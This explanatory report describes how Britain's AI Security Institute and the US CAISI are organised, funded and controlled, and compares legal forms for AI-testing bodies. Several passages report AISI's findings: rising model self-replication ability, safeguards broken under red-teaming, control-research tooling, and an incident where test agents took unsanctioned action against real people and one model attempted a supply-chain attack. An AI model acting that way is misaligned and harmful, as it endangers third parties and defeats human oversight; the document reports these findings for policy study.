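# Quasi-governmental AI safety bodies: how they differ from government agencies and from independent research institutes

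## What makes an AI safety body quasi-governmental?

Since November 2023, Britain, the United States and several other countries have set up publicly funded institutes that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, study how to make them safer and report to policymakers. The two main cases are Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. These institutes are quasi-governmental in that they do public work with public money but lack some of what people expect of a government agency, above all the power to order a company to do anything.

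AISI and CAISI are both legally part of government, although the term "quasi-governmental" suggests otherwise. The AI Security Institute (AISI) describes itself as a directorate, or division, of the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. CAISI sits within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency of the US Department of Commerce. Both resemble research institutes in how they recruit and work, and in needing companies' consent to test unreleased models.

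CAISI recently changed its name again, but it is still the same office in the same agency. President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) describes the order's effects at NASA.

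### Frontier models and their evaluation

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The declaration that governments signed at the Bletchley Park summit in England in November 2023 defined the frontier as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", along with some narrower systems that could do comparable harm. British officials conceded that the term was contested.

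To evaluate such a model is to set it tasks under controlled conditions and record what it does. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), named four areas for AISI's early tests:

- whether a model could help someone commit a cyberattack or make a weapon;
- what harm it might do to society, for instance through biased outputs or manipulation;
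- how well its safeguards hold up under attack;
- whether it could slip out of human control, for instance by deceiving its operators or copying itself.

A recent American example is DualChem, a chemistry test that the company Scale AI developed under a research agreement with CAISI and released in October 2026. Government officials chose the field. Experts assembled 600 questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them, and Scale tested about 30 frontier models on them. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the models were right about half the time, and the best of them about two-thirds of the time. Scale's research lead was more surprised that, in most cases, models answered questions they had already flagged as potentially dangerous. Scale restricts access to the questions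 because a model trained on them could score well without having the skill.

An evaluation of this kind produces a measurement, and someone else has to decide what to do about it. The department said that AISI's evaluations would not be pass/fail tests, and that AISI would not certify any system as safe or be responsible for release decisions.

### Why governments wanted their own testers

Before the Bletchley summit, the companies that built frontier models did most of the testing themselves, and a handful of non-profit groups did some from outside. The British government had assembled a research team, the Frontier AI Taskforce, earlier in 2023, and turned it into the AI Safety Institute (AISI) at the time of the summit. The United States announced its own institute the same month.

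The British department gave several reasons. Developers had no common testing standard, and nobody outside could verify their results. Some tests bear on national security and require very sensitive knowledge that only governments hold. Ministers also needed to understand AI to regulate it well. The department described AISI's mission as minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI.

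Companies test their own models, which is a reason to have an outside tester, but a well-funded university could fill that role. The case for putting the tester inside the state rests on secrecy, because anyone designing a test of whether a model can help with a chemical weapon needs to know which information is dangerous. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) adds that governments have more bargaining power, since a company that refuses a government's request may expect a law to follow, while a charity has no such leverage.

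### Agencies, regulators, institutes and hybrids

A government agency is ordinarily an organisation that the state creates to do its work, staffs with public employees and places under someone who answers to elected politicians. A regulator is a public body with legal power to set binding rules, demand information or impose penalties. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration both tests cars and regulates them. Its staff run cars into walls, publish the data and prescribe national standards, a comparison the Associated Press draws in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). AISI can test a model and publish what it finds, but it cannot require the developer to change anything.

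An independent research institute is not part of any government. It is usually a non-profit or part of a university, and it chooses its own research and answers to its own board. One example is METR, an American non-profit that tests how far AI models can act on their own.

Many organisations fit none of these descriptions. Moe (2001), in *The Emerging Federal Quasi Government*, described American bodies that "commingle legal attributes of the government and private sectors". The Congressional Research Service, in *The Quasi Government* (2011), counted hundreds of them around the federal government alone, including a foundation that accepts gifts for national parks and a venture capital fund. The only trait it found common to all was that none is an "agency" as defined in Title 5 of the US Code, the body of federal law on government organisation and employees.

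The same researchers set out two ways of classifying organisations. The first is a line running from the bodies closest to the executive branch to those furthest from it. The second is a set of four categories, with pure government at one end and pure private organisations at the other. Between them are the "quago", a government body with some private attributes (their example is the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid), and the "quango", a private body with some public attributes, such as the Red Cross. They preferred the line because the boundaries between the four categories are not clear-cut.

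In Britain, "quango" has a looser sense. A UK government guide, *Public Bodies* (2006), said the word had no agreed definition and was misleading because most of the bodies people meant by it were governmental. Officials instead use the term "arm's-length bodies" for organisations that a department funds and oversees but does not run day to day. Current UK government guidance, *Public bodies*, defines a public body as an organisation that uses public funds to deliver a public service but is not a ministerial department.

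The two AI institutes, then, are not hybrids under either country's official test. CAISI is an office within a cabinet department. AISI is part of a ministry, so it does not even count as an arm's-length body.

The older literature is still relevant to these bodies because it explains what governments hope to gain from a hybrid and what they risk. The Congressional Research Service listed motives such as a dislike of creating another bureaucracy and a wish to escape legal ceilings on staff numbers and pay. Its main worry was accountability. The usual controls on agencies, such as the budget and the general management laws, mostly do not apply to hybrids, which leaves them free to pursue their own interests. The researchers also doubted a common defence of hybrids, that distance from government keeps politics out, because some of these bodies come under much the same political pressure as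 regular agencies.

### Six questions about control

A body's official category is a limited guide to how it works. *Public bodies*, an explainer from the Institute for Government, a London think tank, points out that officials sometimes reclassify a body without any significant change in how it is run or what it does. Asking who controls what is more informative. The table lists six such questions, with the usual answers for a regulator and for an independent research institute.

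| Question | Typical regulator | Typical independent research institute |
|---|---|---|
| Who can abolish it? | The legislature, by changing the law behind it | Its board |
| Who appoints and dismisses its head? | Ministers or a president, often within legal limits | Its board |
| Who pays? | Taxpayers, or the industry through fees and levies | Donors, grants and contracts |
| What can it compel? | Information, changes of conduct, penalties | Nothing |
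| Who decides what it publishes? | The regulator, under duties laid down in law | The institute, within any terms it agreed in return for access |
| Whom does it answer to? | The legislature, the courts and, to varying degrees, ministers | Its board and, in practice, its funders |

AISI and CAISI match neither column. British ministers created AISI with a policy paper rather than an act of Parliament, so later ministers could close it without one. The Commerce Department gave CAISI its 2025 name and new priorities by announcement, according to a report at the time by SSTI, an American non-profit that follows innovation policy. Both governments have similarly direct control over the leadership. In April 2026 CAISI's new director lost the job within days of getting it, according to the Associated Press, and the head of NIST is now also acting director. The British government announced AISI's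 new vice-chair, and her second post as security adviser to the AI Taskforce, in the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

Taxpayers fund both. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget.

The American evidence on publication is more revealing. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, relayed accounts from people familiar with the matter that the administration had told CAISI to stop issuing public reports on leading models. By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. The halt may not have covered Chinese models, since NIST's website lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a model the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. On paper, CAISI answers to the commerce secretary through NIST. Two former officials told the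 Associated Press in November 2026 that its staff had also been asked to report informally to a White House office.

In these respects AISI looks like a government unit, and a rather exposed one, but like a research institute it cannot compel companies to give it access to their models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes how, in September 2026, the White House asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days. Until then, AISI had no law it could use to demand access, and an independent institute such as METR would have been in no worse a position.

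### The case for the label and the case against it

The case for calling the two bodies quasi-governmental can start with staffing. Posts in the British civil service normally go to open competition, a rule the Civil Service Commission enforces. In 2024 AISI went to the Commission because the specialists it wanted were used to starting work about a week after applying. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) reports that AISI could then appoint a small number of people outside open competition, provided that the jobs were of agreed types and the candidates had passed technical and behavioural interviews. AISI now tells applicants that it can "operate like a startup", and it has more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. This looks much like the freedom from personnel rules that attracts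 governments to hybrid bodies.

CAISI also draws on people and organizations outside government. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* lists guest-researcher arrangements and collaborations with non-profits alongside federal jobs. CAISI works with companies through signed agreements, rather than the demands a regulator would send. NIST has announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for testing before release.

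There are good arguments against calling AISI quasi-governmental. Its special hiring uses an exception that civil-service law itself provides, under section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act. The Commission monitors the use of this exception and has since extended the same approach to other organisations, so it is weak evidence that AISI is a different kind of body. A lack of legal powers is not unusual in government either. NIST is a government agency, and its staff help industry write voluntary standards. The label may also mislead readers about AISI's independence. One of the tests in the Institute for Government's *When should public bodies exist* is whether a function needs more independence from ministers than a department can give it. British ministers have kept AISI inside the department, but a reader who hears "quasi-governmental" may think it is more independent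 of them than it is.

"Quasi-governmental" misstates the legal status of both bodies, but it accurately describes how they work, because they cannot compel what they need most, which is early access to models. The term is most harmful when people mistake this description for a statement of legal status and take an institute's informal style as evidence that politicians leave it alone.

### The "first wave" and the bodies that no longer fit

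The most widely useful attempt at a definition comes from an October 2024 study by Araujo and colleagues for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, though it does not use the term "quasi-governmental". The study looked at seven jurisdictions and identified the institutes of Britain, the United States and Japan as a "first wave". All three were technical bodies inside government with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI, rather than for AI as a whole, and none had regulatory powers.

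IAPS identified three functions of the institutes, each involving evaluation. Research meant developing the science of AI safety, mostly through experiments. Standards work meant turning tests into guidelines and procedures that companies and governments could adopt. Cooperation meant connecting governments, industry and society, including across borders. At that date, only AISI had published substantial evaluations, and Japan's institute had said it would do no research and development of its own.

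Araujo and colleagues thought that being inside government helped protect the institutes against capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. That is plausible in comparison with an industry-run body, though they also reported concern about how close the institutes were to the companies. They wrote less about pressure from the government itself, which the events of 2026 have made the more urgent problem for CAISI.

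Several bodies fell outside the definition from the start. The European Union's AI Office has a safety unit and does similar testing, but it also regulates the EU's AI market. France's body focused on innovation as well as safety. IAPS left Singapore and Canada unclassified because Singapore had repurposed an existing centre and Canada had barely begun. China's AI Safety Network had only weak links to the state.

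CAISI, one of the original three, has since drifted as well. It is still a technical government body with no power to compel, and it still tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. But its remit, as described in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, now extends well beyond safety to assessing the state of international competition, opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and helping to secure US dominance of international standards. AISI has replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name but remains much closer to what IAPS described.

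## What legal forms can such a body take, and what does each allow?

A government that wants a body to test AI models can choose from at least seven legal forms. They are, from closest to ministers to most distant, a unit inside a department, an office inside a standards agency, an executive agency, a statutory arm's-length body, a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), a government-funded centre at a university or charity, and a network of existing organisations.

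One important difference between these legal forms is whether they give a body legal personality, which allows it to own property, employ people and sign contracts in its own name. Universities and statutory corporations have legal personality. A unit inside a British ministry does not, so the Crown employs its staff and the minister is the party to its contracts. A body's freedom to set pay, handle secrets and publish also depends on the act, contract or agreement under which it operates.

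### Units, offices and executive agencies

A minister can create a unit inside a department by announcing it and funding it, and can close it as easily. AISI has this form, as did Britain's Vaccine Taskforce before it, which the government set up inside the business department in April 2020 to secure Covid-19 vaccines. Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist, led the taskforce until the end of that year, and in 2022 ministers merged it into other public bodies.

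The staff of such a unit are mostly civil servants on civil-service pay, and the Treasury has to approve the highest salaries. They can see classified material once they have security clearance and suitable rooms. The defence and intelligence officials who hold that material work for the same government, so there are few legal obstacles to sharing it. Private money is harder to accept, since a gift from a company whose models the unit tests would be an obvious conflict of interest. The unit can put its own name on a report, but ministers make the final decision on whether to publish it.

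The head of a standards agency, or the minister above, can usually create, rename or close an office inside it, such as CAISI, without legislation. The office's staff are on the agency's payroll, and the ordinary US federal pay scale stops at just under $200,000 a year, far below what AI companies pay senior researchers. But the office gets the agency's security arrangements, reputation for careful measurement and power to sign agreements. US law lets a federal laboratory enter a cooperative research and development agreement with a company. The company may contribute money, staff and equipment, while the laboratory may contribute anything except money and must protect the company's trade secrets. Placing the office in a standards body also partly answers a criticism, recorded by Araujo and colleagues, that the new institutes might duplicate existing standards organisations.

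Congress can give an office more independence from its host agency by establishing it in law and allowing it to be exempted from most of the agency's rules. The U.S. Code's *Advanced Research Projects Agency–Health* places ARPA-H, which funds ambitious medical research, "within the National Institutes of Health" (NIH), the main US agency for medical research. Congress also let the health secretary exempt ARPA-H from NIH's rules. In a March 2023 notice, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2023) announced that the secretary intended to exempt ARPA-H from all NIH policies and requirements, within some limits.

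In Britain, an executive agency is a part of a government department that has its own chief executive and accounts and works under a published framework document. (In American law, the term covers almost any federal department or agency.) Ministers can create one without an act of Parliament. It has no legal personality of its own, so it signs contracts on the minister's behalf. Its staff are civil servants, though it often has some say over their pay below the senior grades. It can hold classified material. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, whose scientists at Porton Down study chemical and biological weapons, became an executive agency in 2001. An executive agency can also earn money, as the Met Office does by selling forecasts to businesses.

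The main advantage of an executive agency over a plain unit is a clearer division of labour, in which ministers set the aims and the chief executive runs the organisation. But the form offers little protection from ministers. Public Health England was an executive agency that had its own laboratories and published widely in its own name. In August 2020, during the pandemic, the health secretary announced that he would replace it, and he did not need an act of Parliament to do so.

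### Arm's-length bodies and the example of ARIA

Parliament can create an arm's-length body by statute, which gives it legal personality and means a minister acting alone cannot abolish it. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk scientific research, shows how much freedom an act can give. The government initially committed £800 million to it.

The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 Explanatory Notes* (2022) explain that ARIA is legally separate from the Crown and owns its own property. It can borrow money, accept gifts, form companies and take stakes in start-ups. It also signs its own contracts. Under ARIA's standard offer letter (2024), the binding agreement is between the researcher and ARIA, with no minister as a party.

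The science secretary appoints ARIA's chair and most of its other non-executive board members, and chose its first chief executive. The chair appoints later chief executives after consulting the other non-executives, and the secretary can block an appointment only on grounds of national security. Ministers cannot dissolve ARIA until ten years after the act passed in February 2022, and even then they must consult it and win a vote in Parliament. A later Parliament could repeal the act sooner. Ministers also still control ARIA's annual grant, so they could cut its budget during those ten years.

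ARIA is free of several rules that bind a department. Some of these freedoms come from legislation and others from DSIT's *ARIA Framework Agreement* (2023), which ARIA signed with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT):

- For ten years, ARIA can pay 24 senior staff more than the Treasury's usual approval thresholds.
- It does not have to follow public procurement rules. Current procurement law excludes it in the same list as MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, Britain's intelligence agencies.
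- The Freedom of Information Act does not apply to it.
- It controls the timing and content of its own announcements, although it tries to give the department advance sight of large ones.
- A single business case covered its first multi-year budget, so it did not have to seek fresh approval for each programme.

Some of these freedoms are less secure than others. The chancellor granted the pay exemption, and the promise about announcements rests on an agreement that confers no legal powers. Ministers could withdraw either without Parliament's approval.

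The act also lets the science secretary demand information from ARIA and order it to stop an activity or partnership in the interests of national security. Such orders may be rare for a body that funds general science, but a body that tested whether AI models could help with weapons would work on national security almost every day. The same clause would therefore give ministers far more control over it.

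ARIA's exemption from freedom of information law drew criticism. *Freedom of Information, but only if no questions are asked*, by the democratic reform group Unlock Democracy, pointed out that US freedom of information law covers DARPA, the defence research agency on which the UK government modelled ARIA. The same law covers ARPA-H. ARIA must still answer requests for environmental information, and Hansard's *ARIA* (2025) records an assurance to the House of Lords that it publishes all its responses.

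The exemption would appeal to an AI tester because developers would worry less about their secrets reaching a newspaper. But British law already has exemptions for trade secrets and national security, so a blanket exemption would mostly shield the body itself. Being covered by the law does not guarantee openness either. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the US government declined to produce key documents about its voluntary testing framework, after reaching an agreement over them in September 2026 with a non-profit that had sued under freedom of information law.

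### Federally funded research and development centers

A federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC) is an American research centre that a private organisation runs for the government. The government sets the mission and pays, and the contractor employs the staff. The nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore are examples. In 2014 NIST, which hosts CAISI, chose the non-profit MITRE to run an FFRDC for cybersecurity.

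The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for US government purchasing, sets out the basic rules in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* (FFRDCs). An FFRDC is supposed to meet a long-term research need that neither the agency's own staff nor ordinary contractors could meet as effectively. The operator can be a university, a group of universities, another non-profit or an industrial company. The centre must be autonomous or a clearly separate unit of its parent.

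An agency can found a federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC) without a new law. Under the revised federal procurement rules in *FAR Part 35* (2025), it must check that no existing source could do the work, publish its plan for comment at least 90 days ahead, notify the White House science office and get approval from the agency's head. It must also have enough expertise to judge the centre's work, so an agency with no knowledge of AI could not delegate the subject to an FFRDC. The Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and NASA must also report to Congress and then wait 60 days. The Commerce Department does not face this last requirement, so it could found an AI-testing FFRDC fairly quickly if it had the money.

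Every FFRDC has a sponsoring agreement with the government. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Sponsoring agreements* lists the points that this document, or the agency's own policies, must cover:

- the centre's purpose and mission;
- how to wind the centre up, and who would then own its assets;
- what happens to any earnings it has kept;
- a ban on competing with other organisations for federal contracts, except contracts to run an FFRDC;
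- whether the centre may work for anyone besides its sponsor, and on what terms.

A sponsoring agreement lasts at most five years at a time. Before renewing it, the sponsor has to review whether it still needs the centre, whether anyone else could do the work and whether the centre has kept its objectivity and independence. If the sponsor no longer needs the centre, the centre must close unless another agency takes it over. For the Energy Department's laboratories, the operating contract also serves as the sponsoring agreement, under a standard clause in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Federally funded research and development center sponsoring agreement* (2024).

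An FFRDC's most valuable feature for AI testing is its special access. It can use government and supplier data "beyond that which is common to the normal contractual relationship", including sensitive and proprietary data, and it can work with government employees and facilities. Staff with the right clearances could study classified material on biological weapons alongside confidential information from suppliers. However, these rules do not require a developer to show the centre a model it has not supplied to the government.

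In return for this access, the centre must operate in the public interest with objectivity and independence, disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor and stay free of organizational conflicts of interest. Such a conflict arises when a contractor's other business could bias its work or give it an unfair advantage. A company that sells computing power to AI developers, or earns fees from them for testing, would have trouble qualifying to run an AI-testing centre. These duties protect the centre's independence from commercial interests much better than its independence from the government, because it may keep nothing from its government sponsor.

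A federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC) may not compete with private firms, because its access to privileged information would give it an edge. An AI-testing FFRDC could not bid against Scale AI for another agency's testing contract, though its parent organisation could do so through its other units. The centre may do work for other agencies only when the private sector does not offer it, a condition that would become harder to meet as commercial AI testing grows.

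Federal pay scales do not apply to the contractor's employees, although the government limits how much of any one salary it will reimburse. The contractor also signs its own subcontracts. The sponsoring agreement determines whether the centre can work for companies and take private money. Researchers have less freedom to publish than at a university. The Federal Acquisition Regulation encourages agencies to share research results with the private sector, subject to the agencies' rules on national security and data protection, so the sponsor would probably decide whether sensitive AI results are published.

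The government is rewriting the whole purchasing regulation, including these rules. The Department of Commerce (2025) directed its contracting officers to start using the revised text on 15 January 2026. According to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026), nearly all agencies have adopted such revisions, and the government formally proposed the new part on research contracts on 18 September 2026. The new wording for FFRDCs is plainer, but the access, duties and five-year limit are the same.

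### Universities, charities and networks

A government can also pay a university or charity to host a centre. A grant agreement creates the centre, which ends when the funder stops paying or the host closes it. The host employs the staff on its own pay scales, signs the contracts and can usually accept private donations. The MRC Centre for Global Infectious Disease Analysis at Imperial College London, funded by the UK's public Medical Research Council, is an influential example. In March 2020, days before the UK went into lockdown, its researchers published under their own names an estimate that an unchecked Covid-19 epidemic would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain.

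Universities are poorly suited to classified work because they depend on open publication and on students and staff from many countries. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology keeps such work off its main campus and does it at Lincoln Laboratory, which it runs under a different legal form, the federally funded research and development center (FFRDC).

A network is the loosest form. Organisations agree to work together, often through a memorandum, and the network ends when they stop. It has no legal identity, so it cannot employ anyone, hold confidential information or sign a contract. A member has to do these things for it, under that member's own rules. The US Laboratory Response Network, which dates from 1999, links federal, state and local laboratories to identify biological and chemical threats quickly, but each laboratory still belongs to its own government or institution. Among the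 AI bodies in the Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, France's is closest to a network because a computer-science institute and a measurement laboratory run it jointly.

It is not clear that using an existing organisation is faster than founding a new one. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, thought that institutes built from scratch were moving faster, while repurposed ones benefited from established procedures and expertise. Its evidence was mixed, since Singapore's repurposed centre had already tested a frontier model. With so few cases, differences in funding and political support could easily explain the pattern.

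### One test under four forms

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in a month, and the government wants to know whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The testers need secret knowledge of which steps usually defeat an attacker, because help with an easy step matters little. They also need virologists and AI engineers, who are scarce and expensive. The developer has to trust them with an unreleased product. They need to be able to publish the results, at least in summary, or nobody outside government will learn anything from the test.

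A unit inside a government department has the best access to secret knowledge, because its cleared staff can consult the defence scientists at Porton Down directly. Hiring is harder, and AISI needed an exception to the normal recruitment rules. Developers can rely on official secrecy, but they may worry that the ministers who receive the results also write the laws. Politicians can also stop the unit from publishing, as the Trump administration reportedly did with CAISI's public reports.

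A statutory body on ARIA's model could pay for the virologists and engineers, and it could publish without asking permission. Its exemption from freedom of information law might reassure the developer. Getting secret knowledge would be harder, since defence officials would have to agree to share it with an organisation outside the Crown. A national security order could also still stop the test. Delay would be another problem if the body did not exist yet. The government announced its plan for what became ARIA in December 2019, and the act passed more than two years later.

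An FFRDC meets the first two needs well, because it has special access to government data and can pay salaries outside the federal scales. It meets the need for trust only partly. Its conflict-of-interest rules should keep the developer's rivals out, but anything the developer tells the centre may reach the sponsoring agency. It would probably fail on publication, because the sponsor's security rules would cover results about biological weapons.

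The university centre has the opposite strengths. It can publish, and it may already employ good virologists, though it will struggle to match industry pay for engineers. A developer might trust professors more than officials, or might worry about security on an open campus. The centre has no access to secret knowledge, so its staff could test the model only against the open literature and might miss dangerous answers.

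None of the four forms meets all the requirements, mainly because the people who can see secret information usually need permission to publish. A government could divide the job. A cleared unit or FFRDC would run the sensitive tests, and a second body that controls its own publications would check the methods and issue a public summary. That would help only if the second body could see enough to notice a misleading summary. The developer would still have to agree to the test.

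### The forms compared

The table applies the earlier six questions about control to each form. The entries describe the usual case, and the statutory row follows ARIA.

| Form | Who can abolish it? | Who appoints its head? | Who pays? | What can it compel? | Who decides what it publishes? | Whom does it answer to? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit in a department | Ministers | Ministers or senior officials | The department | Nothing | Ministers | Ministers |
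| Office in a standards agency | The agency's head or a minister, unless a law created it | The agency's head or a minister | The host agency, sometimes with company contributions | Nothing | The host agency and the minister above it | The agency's head |
| Executive agency | Ministers | The department | The department, plus any fees | Only what the law lets its minister compel | The agency, within its framework document | Ministers, and Parliament for its spending |
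| Statutory arm's-length body | Ministers with Parliament's consent, after ten years | The chair, whom a minister appoints | A government grant, plus any gifts or loans | Nothing, unless its act grants powers | The body | Its board, ministers and Parliament |
| FFRDC | The sponsoring agency | The contractor | The sponsoring agency, plus any outside work it allows | Nothing | The contractor, within the sponsor's rules | The sponsoring agency |
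| University or charity centre | The host, or the funder by ending the grant | The host | Government grants, plus any donations | Nothing | Its researchers, within the grant's terms | The host and the funder |
| Network | Its members | Its members, if it has a head | Its members or a government grant | Nothing | Each member | Each member's own superiors |

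## How is Britain's AI Security Institute set up?

AISI is a research unit inside the Cabinet Office, the ministry that supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of the government. No act of Parliament constrains ministers' decisions about AISI, so they were able to change its name and remit in February 2025 and move it between ministries in July 2026.

### From taskforce to institute

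The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) traces AISI to the Foundation Model Taskforce, which began work in April 2023 and was soon renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, joined as chair that June. In the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), he recalled finding one AI researcher in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). By May 2024, six months after the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, there were more than 30. The Civil Service's *Director AISI*, a job advertisement from June 2026, put AISI's staff at about 200, over 100 of them technical.

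Hogarth is still the chair, but the people running AISI day to day have changed several times. Oliver Ilott was director in 2024. Adam Beaumont, previously chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, took over in 2025 and was still interim director in the spring of 2026. The June advertisement was for a director who would handle policy, national security and operations and rank equally with a chief research officer in charge of the science. By the end of November AISI had two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

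Jade Leung, who had led an AI governance team at OpenAI, became chief technology officer in 2024 and later also advised the prime minister on AI. She left both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026, for personal reasons according to the Cabinet Office, and became vice-chair. She also holds a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

### A start-up under civil-service rules

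In a September 2024 job advertisement, *Recruitment Lead*, DSIT told applicants that AISI was "not your normal civil service team". AISI has an outside chair, as arm's-length bodies usually do, whereas a directorate normally has only a director who reports to a more senior official. Hogarth, the chair, was an early investor in Anthropic, one of the companies whose models AISI tests. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), he sold his stake after joining, to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic's value rose from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to nearly $900 billion by May 2026.

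AISI also has an outside advisory board, whose members have included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the head of GCHQ. The board cannot appoint or dismiss AISI's leaders, as a charity's board could, and its chair has no legal powers to use against a minister.

Pay is high by civil service standards but low for the AI industry. The Star reported that staff below the senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year, and that many turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies for what some of them call a "tour of duty".

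AISI departs furthest from normal practice in recruitment. It has a "class approval", an exception to open competition that lets it fill an agreed type of job several times without asking the Civil Service Commission about each person.

The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) names 15 people whom AISI appointed under such exceptions and reported between April and October 2025. They include the chief information security officer and the heads of testing and alignment. Pay Band 2 is normally the grade of a director who runs a division of a ministry, but the Commission also counts anyone paid at that level, so the list includes several software and research engineers.

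All 15 appointments were for 24 months. That suits people who want to work in government briefly, but it means AISI is constantly recruiting. The approvals for the heads of testing and alignment would expire in spring 2027 without an extension or a new appointment.

None of the 15 was on secondment, an arrangement in which someone works for the government while still employed elsewhere. Other British public bodies use secondments freely, and the same list includes lawyers on loan to the competition regulator from private firms. DSIT has said it had many secondees, and AISI agreed in 2024 to exchange staff with Canada's institute. But a secondee from an AI company would still be employed by a firm whose models AISI tests, which is a good reason to prefer temporary contracts for senior technical jobs.

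In May 2024, AISI also announced that it would open an office in San Francisco to recruit there and work more closely with the American institute. Few directorates of British ministries have offices abroad, but many of the people AISI wants to hire, and several of the companies whose models it tests, are in or near San Francisco.

### What AISI does

AISI's best-known work is evaluating models. Ilott and Leung, in *Our First Year*, described three main methods:

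- Automated benchmarks put hundreds of questions to a model to get a quick reading of its abilities.
- In red-teaming, specialists play the attacker and try to get dangerous help from the model.
- Uplift studies resemble clinical trials. Volunteers, such as novices or computer science students, attempt a potentially harmful task with a model's help, and researchers measure how much difference the help makes.

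AISI had evaluated 16 models by November 2024. Beaumont (2025), in *Our 2025 year in review*, put the total at more than 30.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on two years of this testing. Models' success rate on tests of the skills they would need to copy themselves onto other computers rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. AISI treats these skills as preconditions for escaping human control, so the result shows that models were becoming more able to escape, but not whether they would try.

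AISI found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested, but some were much harder to get past than others. For some kinds of malicious request, one of two models released six months apart took experts 40 times as much effort to get past as the other.

In July 2026, AISI published a comparison of the hacking abilities of closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, and open-weight models, which anyone can download. The best recent open models performed about as well as closed ones released four to seven months earlier, according to *Updates on AISI's work*. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A government that learns of a dangerous ability in a closed model may therefore have only about half a year before a freely available model has it too.

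Testing of this kind can do harm. During a routine AISI hacking evaluation in 2026, AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". AISI itself disclosed the incident and changed the security of its test systems. In October it published an analysis of why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on).

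AISI also gives away the software it uses. In 2024 it released Inspect, a library of code for building and running evaluations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several other national institutes and independent testers use it, including some in the United States. Later tools include ControlArena, for experiments on supervising models that might work against their users, and Transect, which helps a human follow what an AI agent did during a long test. This software gives AISI some influence over how others test models, without any legal power.

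AISI also funds outside research. Its first Challenge Fund offered researchers up to £200,000 each. The Alignment Project, which pays for research into making AI systems behave as intended, had £27 million from AISI and its partners and chose its first 60 projects in February 2026. AISI has also paid Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, to interview AI researchers about how soon AI might automate their own work. Some independent institutes are therefore partly AISI's contractors, which makes them harder to distinguish from the state.

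### A directorate without an act

The clearest official evidence of AISI's legal position is its absence from two lists published on 14 July 2026. In a statement on who answered for its spending, DSIT (2026) named two executive agencies and six arm's-length bodies of the type that includes ARIA. AISI was not among them, which means it belonged to the core department. In its annual report, DSIT (2026) described the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific questions, and a committee on regulatory reform as "functionally independent" parts of the department. AISI was not listed there either, so on paper it had less independence than some other units in the same ministry.

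AISI's setup affects who answers to Parliament for its money. A body like ARIA normally has a chief executive who is personally responsible to Parliament for the money the body receives. AISI's director reported through the ordinary chain of command, via a director general, to the department's top official, who answered for the money.

Ilott and Leung wrote in November 2024 that ministers planned to put AISI on a statutory footing, which they called a critical step towards "the power and independence required" for its work. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, the minister replied that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). Two years after the original promise, there was still no act. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee,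 observed that Britain had no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI.

### The change of name as a test of control

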